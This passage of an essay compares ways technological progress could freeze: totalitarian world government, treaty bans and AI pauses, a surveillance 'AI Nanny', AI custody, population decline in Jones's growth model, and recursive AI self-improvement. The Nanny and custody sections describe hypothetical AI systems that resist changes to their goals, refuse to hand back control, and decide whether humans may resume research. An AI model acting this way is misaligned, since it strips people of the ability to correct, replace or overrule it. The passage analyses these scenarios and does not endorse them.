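A regime can hide this comparison by cutting itself off, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind its neighbours. Japan's rulers cut off most foreign contact in the 1630s and kept power for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours to fear, so it could stagnate indefinitely. Caplan thinks stagnation would help it last, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against dangerous change.

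Caplan expects surveillance to do little to prolong a totalitarian regime, because the main threat comes from secret doubters inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them. Life extension could solve the succession problem by keeping the same leader in office, and he thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had never aged.

Bryan Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for a thousand years or more, at 5 percent. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most about a one in five chance, since a 25 percent risk in a fifth of cases already adds up to 5 percent. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork, but he evidently thinks the risk depends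 heavily on whether there is more than one government.

Tegmark's "1984" scenario is a narrower version of the same thing. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a human-led surveillance state that permanently prevents superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. If Caplan is right, the ban would probably widen, because the rulers would also benefit from banning anything else that might disturb their position.

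"Reversion", the scenario in which survivors farm with medieval tools, also begins with a human decision, but very few humans make it. In Tegmark's story, the small group that controls the first superintelligence kills most of the world's population with an engineered pandemic that targets people who understand science and technology. The group then uses robots to empty and demolish the cities. Conn compares the resulting society to the Amish, whose way of life did not begin with a mass killing.

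### An AI built to hold us back

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a custodian that people would build on purpose. He wants to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself far beyond human control, until people understand how to make it go well. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and would control a worldwide surveillance system and a large number of robots. Goertzel would give it instructions to:

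- keep its original goals and not rapidly increase its own intelligence
- work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

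He chose 200 years for convenience, but he insists on some limit because he thinks a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. His academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity forever.

The main technical objection is that a safe Nanny may be nearly as hard to build as the friendly superintelligence it is meant to give people time to design. *Nanny AI*, a short reference page, attributes this objection to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Goertzel disagrees because the Nanny would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself, which he considers the hardest part. But a mistake in the Nanny's goals could still make a guardian meant to last 200 years permanent, because it would resist changes to them.

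Even a Nanny that worked as designed might not give up power. After eight generations without disease or poverty, people might strongly oppose handing control to an unfamiliar AI, and the Nanny's instructions would then conflict. If the handover did happen, people would regain control of their own development only if the new AI allowed it.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who decides | How much it freezes | Can people reverse it? | How it works | How long it could last |
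|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI custody | The AI | AI research alone, or almost everything, depending on the AI's motive | Only if the AI agrees | AI police, or control of land and materials | Perhaps a billion years |
| Relinquishment | Governments, by treaty | Particular technologies | Yes, and one powerful country can end it alone | Inspections and whistleblowers | Until a major country leaves or cheats |
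| Worldwide preventive policing | Governments, or one dominant country | Little research, if its operators keep to its purpose | Yes at first, but less easily if someone captures it | Constant surveillance and fast intervention | As long as states keep cooperating |
| "1984" | A ruling elite | Some AI research, and probably much more | Only if the rulers change or lose control | Surveillance and punishment | Perhaps centuries, or much longer if rulers solve succession |
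| "Reversion" | A small group with a superintelligence | Nearly all modern technology | Not while robots enforce it | Robots, and the loss of technical knowledge | Over a millennium |
| AI Nanny | Its builders, perhaps with governments' consent | Superintelligence and anything else that threatens the Nanny | Not before the handover | Surveillance and robots | 200 years by design |

Freezes that humans choose are generally easier to end than those an AI imposes, but they don't always restrict less. "Reversion" stops far more than Tegmark's gatekeeper would, and a treaty that lasted a thousand years would prevent more progress than an AI that lifted its freeze after ten.

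### Where human rule would be worse

A human surveillance state would probably damage moral understanding more than an AI that feared only a rival AI. Such an AI could mostly ignore arguments about justice. Caplan's rulers depend on human officials, who can change their minds, so they have to control which ideas those officials hear. They would also have to ban free discussion of whether the freeze is justified, the question that people under custody would most need to ask.

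Human rulers would also be worse than an AI at telling dangerous research from harmless research. An AI that knew far more than its subjects could let them study nearly everything and intervene only at a late stage. An official who doesn't understand a proposal has a strong reason to refuse it, because approving a disaster would end his career, while nobody would notice if his refusal prevented a cure. The state also couldn't make up for the lost research by supplying better medicines, as an AI custodian with mature technology could, because it would have only what people had invented by the time of the freeze.

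Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quotes a speech from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that promises a future of fear and torment. Human regimes have used terror to keep people obedient. An AI custodian could be just as cruel, but would gain nothing practical from it. Caplan also says that drugs or genetic engineering might make people so docile that terror became unnecessary. That would be less violent, but the freeze would be harder to end, because a population bred to agree with its rulers would have lost the ability to object.

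A human state is better in one important respect: its rulers have human minds, so they might change course because they feel ashamed, fall in love with a dissident or wonder what their grandchildren will think of them. Gorbachev was an insider, and no reformer would have got his job if his colleagues had considered only hardliners. If rulers used AI to choose their successors or staff their police, this advantage would mostly disappear.

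### Does it help to have chosen it?

People who choose a freeze for themselves can weigh what they are giving up, keep the kinds of progress they care about most and change their minds later. Being able to change their minds greatly affects the size of the loss, because people who ended a freeze after a few thousand years would lose very little compared with those in a permanent one. Choosing may also have value apart from its results. A monk who gives up his possessions is as poor as a man whose possessions were stolen, but most of us think only the second man has been wronged.

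However, the people who chose the freeze would be a tiny minority of those who lived under it. If Earth supports 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom estimates, today's eight billion people would make up fewer than one in a million. Everyone else would live under a decision they had no part in, much as they would if an AI had imposed the freeze.

Thomas Jefferson raised this problem about ordinary laws in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He held that the earth belongs to the living, and worked out from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Madison replied that people also inherit benefits from the dead, so they may owe something in return, and that we can assume people accept a law if they could repeal it and don't.

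A freeze that prevented extinction would benefit the people born under it. But Madison's argument about repeal works only if each generation can repeal the ban. Besides the right to vote, people would need to know what they are missing, and enough of them would have to be able to restart the research. After "reversion", nobody would know how to do that. A ban on AI research alone would be much easier to undo, provided that libraries kept the papers and universities went on teaching mathematics and computing.

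The Amish baptise people as adults, so each generation can renew or reject the choice to live without technology such as tractors. Most young people join, and those who decline can live in the surrounding society. The Amish also use that society's hospitals, so they still have access to surgery. A worldwide freeze would leave no outside society to move to or rely on. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Their staying would therefore not be evidence that they consented.

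### What if the ban stops the cure?

A ban meant to reduce risk can also block the inventions that would reduce it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that faster and broader research would be safer if every dangerous technology has some antidote. If technologies arrive one at a time in random order, the antidote comes before the danger half the time. If several arrive together, the antidote may also arrive with the danger. But with 100 technologies arriving in batches of ten, this broader research raises the chance of having the antidote in time only from 50 to about 55 percent.

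A freeze that humans chose could still make catastrophe more likely if it began at the wrong time. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives 20 years before its antidote, and each year in between brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18 percent. If research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to ten years and the risk to just under 10 percent. If a government froze all research during the gap and kept it frozen for 500 years, catastrophe would be over 99 percent likely. A freeze that began before the dangerous invention would avoid this risk.

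Bostrom replies that people don't have to treat all technologies alike. His alternative, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, because the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually do. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would encourage better ways of detecting disease outbreaks.

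Differential development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, requires officials to predict what an invention will do, and critics doubt that they can. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that the countries most likely to obey a ban on laser enrichment are those that want it for power stations. Huemer (2020) argues that nearly every technology that can do great good can also do great harm, such as genetic engineering, which could make people healthier but could also make diseases deadlier. But some protective technologies, such as air filters and face masks, are hard to misuse. Bostrom accepts that differential development can't solve the problem if destruction is permanently much easier than defence, so he also considers surveillance.

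### Pause or permanent halt?

Most current proposals to slow AI are pauses, with an end date or a condition for ending. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's October 2025 statement is much closer to a freeze. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

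The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, track the chips they need and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Existing AI applications would stay available. The restrictions would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risks.

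In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps that would slow AI or make it easier to supervise, but would not stop it. According to the news agency ANI (September 2026), the steps were outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it.

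A pause without an end date can become permanent if nobody can satisfy its conditions. Hanson's worry about the long reflection also applies, since a determined minority could prolong a ban that only a broad consensus can lift. The research ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft could also delay its own end, because scientists might need to do some of the banned research to learn how to make AI safe.

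None of these proposals would stop medicine, physics or population growth, and all of them leave the decision with people. A permanent ban on superintelligence would hold people back as much as Tegmark's gatekeeper would, but any later generation could repeal it.

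## Could development stall with nobody stopping it?

Repealing a ban brings growth back only if growth would have continued without the ban. Even in a free society, growth might fade without anyone intending it, because each discovery may take more work than the last and there may be fewer people to do the work. Bostrom's "plateauing" covers this case as well as custody, because his definition doesn't depend on what caused the halt.

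### Ideas are getting harder to find

The evidence that discovery takes more and more work comes mainly from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity is the amount of growth per researcher. If ten people once kept output growing at 2 percent a year and it now takes twenty, research productivity has halved.

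Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35 percent a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8 percent a year. For the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, it has fallen by about 5 percent a year. In medicine, the OECD explains, research productivity is measured by comparing the years of life saved by better treatment with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. It has fallen at a similar rate for both cancer and heart disease.

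Perhaps each field runs out of ideas while people keep opening new ones, as they went from steam to electricity to semiconductors to gene editing. Bloom and colleagues test this with figures for the whole American economy, which would include gains from new fields. Research effort there has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

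The study's title overstates its finding. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, say they would object much less to the paper under that title. Suppose the same plant breeders add one bushel per acre every year. That is 2 percent growth when the yield is 50 bushels, and half a percent when it is 200. By this measure, research productivity has fallen by three quarters, yet the breeders are as inventive as ever and the harvest will keep rising. The finding therefore points to a slowdown, and a halt would also require the second cause.

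### How much would a shrinking population discover?

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to keep its size. United Nations figures from 2019 put the rate at 1.8 in the United States, 1.6 in Germany, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If generations are 30 years apart, a lasting rate of 1.8 would shrink a population by about half a percent a year, and 1.4 by a little over 1 percent. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. Most people now live where birth rates are too low to keep the population stable, according to Simon & Schuster's summary of *After the Spike*, a book by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso. They expect the world's population to reach 10 billion within a few decades and then fall steeply, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

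Charles Jones, who also worked on the study of research productivity, asked what this would do to discovery. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a model in which anyone may have a useful idea while working. Let *A* be the stock of knowledge, which also sets income per person, and *L* the number of people. Knowledge grows at the rate

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = α*L*/*A*^β.

More people means faster growth, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge piles up. The data on research productivity suggest that β is about 3. We can solve the equation in three steps:

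1. Multiply both sides by *A*^β, which gives *A*^(β−1) × d*A*/d*t* = α*L*.
2. Add up both sides over time. The left becomes (*A*^β − *A*₀^β)/β, where *A*₀ is today's knowledge. The right becomes α times the total number of years that people have lived since today.
3. Divide by *A*₀^β. Today's growth rate is *g*₀ = α*L*₀/*A*₀^β, so (*A*/*A*₀)^β = 1 + β*g*₀ × *T*, where *T* is the total number of years lived, divided by today's population.

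Future knowledge depends on how many years of human life are still to come. If the population shrinks at a steady rate η, those years have a finite total, however long we wait, and *T* can never exceed 1/η. Knowledge therefore levels off at

*A*₀(1 + β*g*₀/η)^(1/β).

If knowledge grows at 1 percent a year today and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, knowledge and income per person would level off at the cube root of 4, or 1.59, times today's levels. They would level off because all the years people live from now on would add up to only a hundred years at today's population. Half the remaining gain would come in the first 49 years.

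Jones calls this the Empty Planet. With slightly different estimates from the same data, he gets a final gain of about 90 percent. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, growth would stop at 2.7 times today's level, so a falling population alone is enough to end it.

### A custodian that only limits numbers

The same equation shows what happens if a custodian holds the population constant and changes nothing else. *T* is then simply the number of years that have passed, so

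*A* = *A*₀(1 + β*g*₀*t*)^(1/β).

Knowledge never stops growing, but each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. The first takes about 230 years, the next about 1,900 and the third about 15,000.

The table uses today's population of 8 billion, initial growth of 1 percent a year and β = 3, with today's level of knowledge set to 1.

| Population | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years |
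|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 1.59 | Nobody left | Nobody left |
| Constant at 8 billion | 3.1 | 31 | 311 |
| Constant at 80 billion | 6.7 | 67 | 669 |
| Constant at 10,000 | 1.00001 | 1.01 | 3.4 |

Human knowledge eventually scales with the cube root of population, so ten times as many people would know only about 2.15 times as much. An AI that capped births to save resources would therefore slow human discovery without ending it, and after the first few thousand years the size of the cap would matter less than one might expect.

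A very low population cap could effectively freeze development. Tegmark's zookeeper might keep only a minimal breeding population. If that meant 10,000 people, they would add about 1 percent to human knowledge in a million years. They might even lose some of what they already knew. Jones cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that Tasmania's stock of technology declined over thousands of years and that the smaller population of Flinders Island died out. Books and computers would help a captive population remember, but Jones's equation assumes that nobody ever forgets anything, so it probably overestimates the progress of small groups.

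It may also be too pessimistic about large populations. Only about one person in 900 works full-time in research, so a population of constant size could put ten times as many people into it, which would bring about the same long-run gain as a tenfold increase in population. The share of people in research can't keep rising indefinitely either, since it can't exceed 100%.

### Would people stay stuck?

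The Empty Planet requires fertility to stay low for a very long time. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, 8 billion people would fall to about 360,000 in a thousand years and to nobody in about 2,300. Low fertility therefore can't produce a lasting plateau, because either the decline ends and discovery goes on slowly, or humanity dies out.

The population decline might end because some groups go on having many children. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If 1 percent of the world's people belonged to groups that grew by 1 percent a year, while everyone else shrank by 1 percent, the total would fall for about 230 years, to a fifth of its present size, and then rise. This depends on the children staying in the group and keeping its habits, and many would presumably leave. Even if the population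 recovered, discovery might not, because some of the groups with the largest families today, such as the Amish, take children out of school early.

Changes in policy and culture could also raise birth rates. According to Penguin's description of their book, Spears and Geruso argue that lifting the burdens on parents and carers would go together with stabilising the population. Jones mentions a suggestion that fertility in Japan and parts of Europe might recover as the status of women improves. Both are hopes about what people would do if raising children took less sacrifice, and neither has a record of success yet.

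Longer lives would also help. If nobody died of old age and each woman still had only 1.4 children, each generation would be 0.7 times the size of the last, but the generations would accumulate, and the population would level off at about 3.3 times the size of the first generation. A custodian that banned life extension would prevent this.

In Jones's model, parents care about their descendants but ignore the chance that an extra child will discover something useful to everybody, so they have fewer children than would be best. A subsidy could correct this, but only if it comes early enough. Once there is a great deal of knowledge and few people, one more discoverer adds almost nothing to growth, and the extra reason to have children disappears. In his main example, the population shrinks by half a percent a year, and a subsidy comes too late once productivity growth has fallen to 0.1 percent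 a year. Starting from 1 percent growth, his equations imply that this would take about 240 years, by which time the population would be 30 percent of its present size.

Nothing locks anyone into this trap, though. Past the turning point, a shrinking population is the best outcome by Jones's standard, which counts how well off a family's members are over time and how much they value having descendants. A generation that cared more about people who don't yet exist could choose to have three children each, and the population would grow again. Jones says his results are not a forecast.

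### Stuck at a dangerous level

A plateau could also become permanent if it lasted long enough for a disaster to happen. MacAskill argues that a long plateau at a dangerous level of technology raises the risk of collapse. A ban would carry the same danger if it began after a dangerous invention but before a defence against it.

Jones's model gives some idea of how much a falling population could matter here. Suppose each year on the plateau brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe until people find a defence, and finding it takes 50 percent more knowledge than we have now. A constant population would find it in about 79 years, with a total risk of catastrophe of 8 percent. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year would take about 157 years, with a risk of 15 percent. If the defence instead took 60 percent more knowledge, the constant population would need about a century, and the shrinking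 one would never find it, because its knowledge would level off at 59 percent above today's.

I invented these numbers, and the gap between "later" and "never" is so narrow only because I chose figures close to the limit. A smaller population might also be less dangerous, with fewer people able to build a weapon. But the example shows one way that drifting to a halt could be worse than custody. A custodian that wanted people to survive would protect them from their own technology, while people who had merely run out of researchers would have nobody to protect them.

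### Could AI do the research?

Both causes of stagnation assume that people do the discovering. Jones allows that AI might make us productive enough at generating ideas to keep living standards rising while the population falls. With β at 3 in his equation, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep knowledge growing by 1 percent. If the population is shrinking by 1 percent a year, AI has to raise the effort per person by about 4 percent a year. That is slow compared with the recent growth of AI, but it would multiply effort per person more than fiftyfold every century, and physical limits must eventually stop that growth.

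The more dramatic possibility is that AI improves itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even if nobody adds any more human researchers or computing power. Better AI speeds up research on algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. The loop accelerates if

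(return to research) × *r* × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to be tripling every year, so the return is 1. The figure of 6.5 measures how strongly AI capabilities respond to better algorithms. The unknown is *r*, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

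To estimate *r*, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was mixed. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well below 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower still.

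However, the threshold is no more certain than the estimate. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 figure, one of several that Cunningham and colleagues list. A 2026 estimate puts the improvement at tenfold a year across the whole process of building a model. That makes the return to research about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7 percent, which 9 percent would exceed. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to 18 percent. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two members of the Cunningham team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

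The direct evidence is also mixed. In one comparison by Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to speed up a small language model's training, which people had already made 33 times faster, but The Decoder reports that the AIs made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low branches. If that is all it can do, it brings forward the easy discoveries but still leaves people with the hard ones.

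A real acceleration might also fail to reach medicine or farming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics, whereas a cancer drug has to be tested in patients. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. For a society short of researchers, slow progress in broad capabilities would be worth more than rapid progress confined to software.

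So automated research makes an undirected standstill much less likely than Jones's model alone would suggest, though it does not rule one out. But a society might avoid the Empty Planet by building AI that could then hold it in custody. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors could do enormous good in science and healthcare, and might also increase the risk of people losing control.

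### What a custodian takes away

If development stalls with nobody stopping it, people can still restart it. Even a small minority can begin having more children, training more scientists, or building better machines without anyone else's agreement. They may not want to, and the longer they wait the fewer of them there will be, but each generation can decide again. Under AI custody, research might not resume even if everyone wanted it to.

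How much a custodian destroys by freezing development depends on how far development would have gone without one. In the earlier example, people in custody are six doublings of income above subsistence. If free people would have stopped at an income 59 percent higher, or two thirds of a doubling, they lose about 10 percent of the wellbeing they could have had under a permanent freeze. If a constant population would have kept making discoveries for a million years, it would have gained about five doublings, and the loss is about 45 percent. Someone who expects free societies to run out of researchers should therefore think a custodian takes much less from them, unless the loss includes the chance to prove that forecast wrong.
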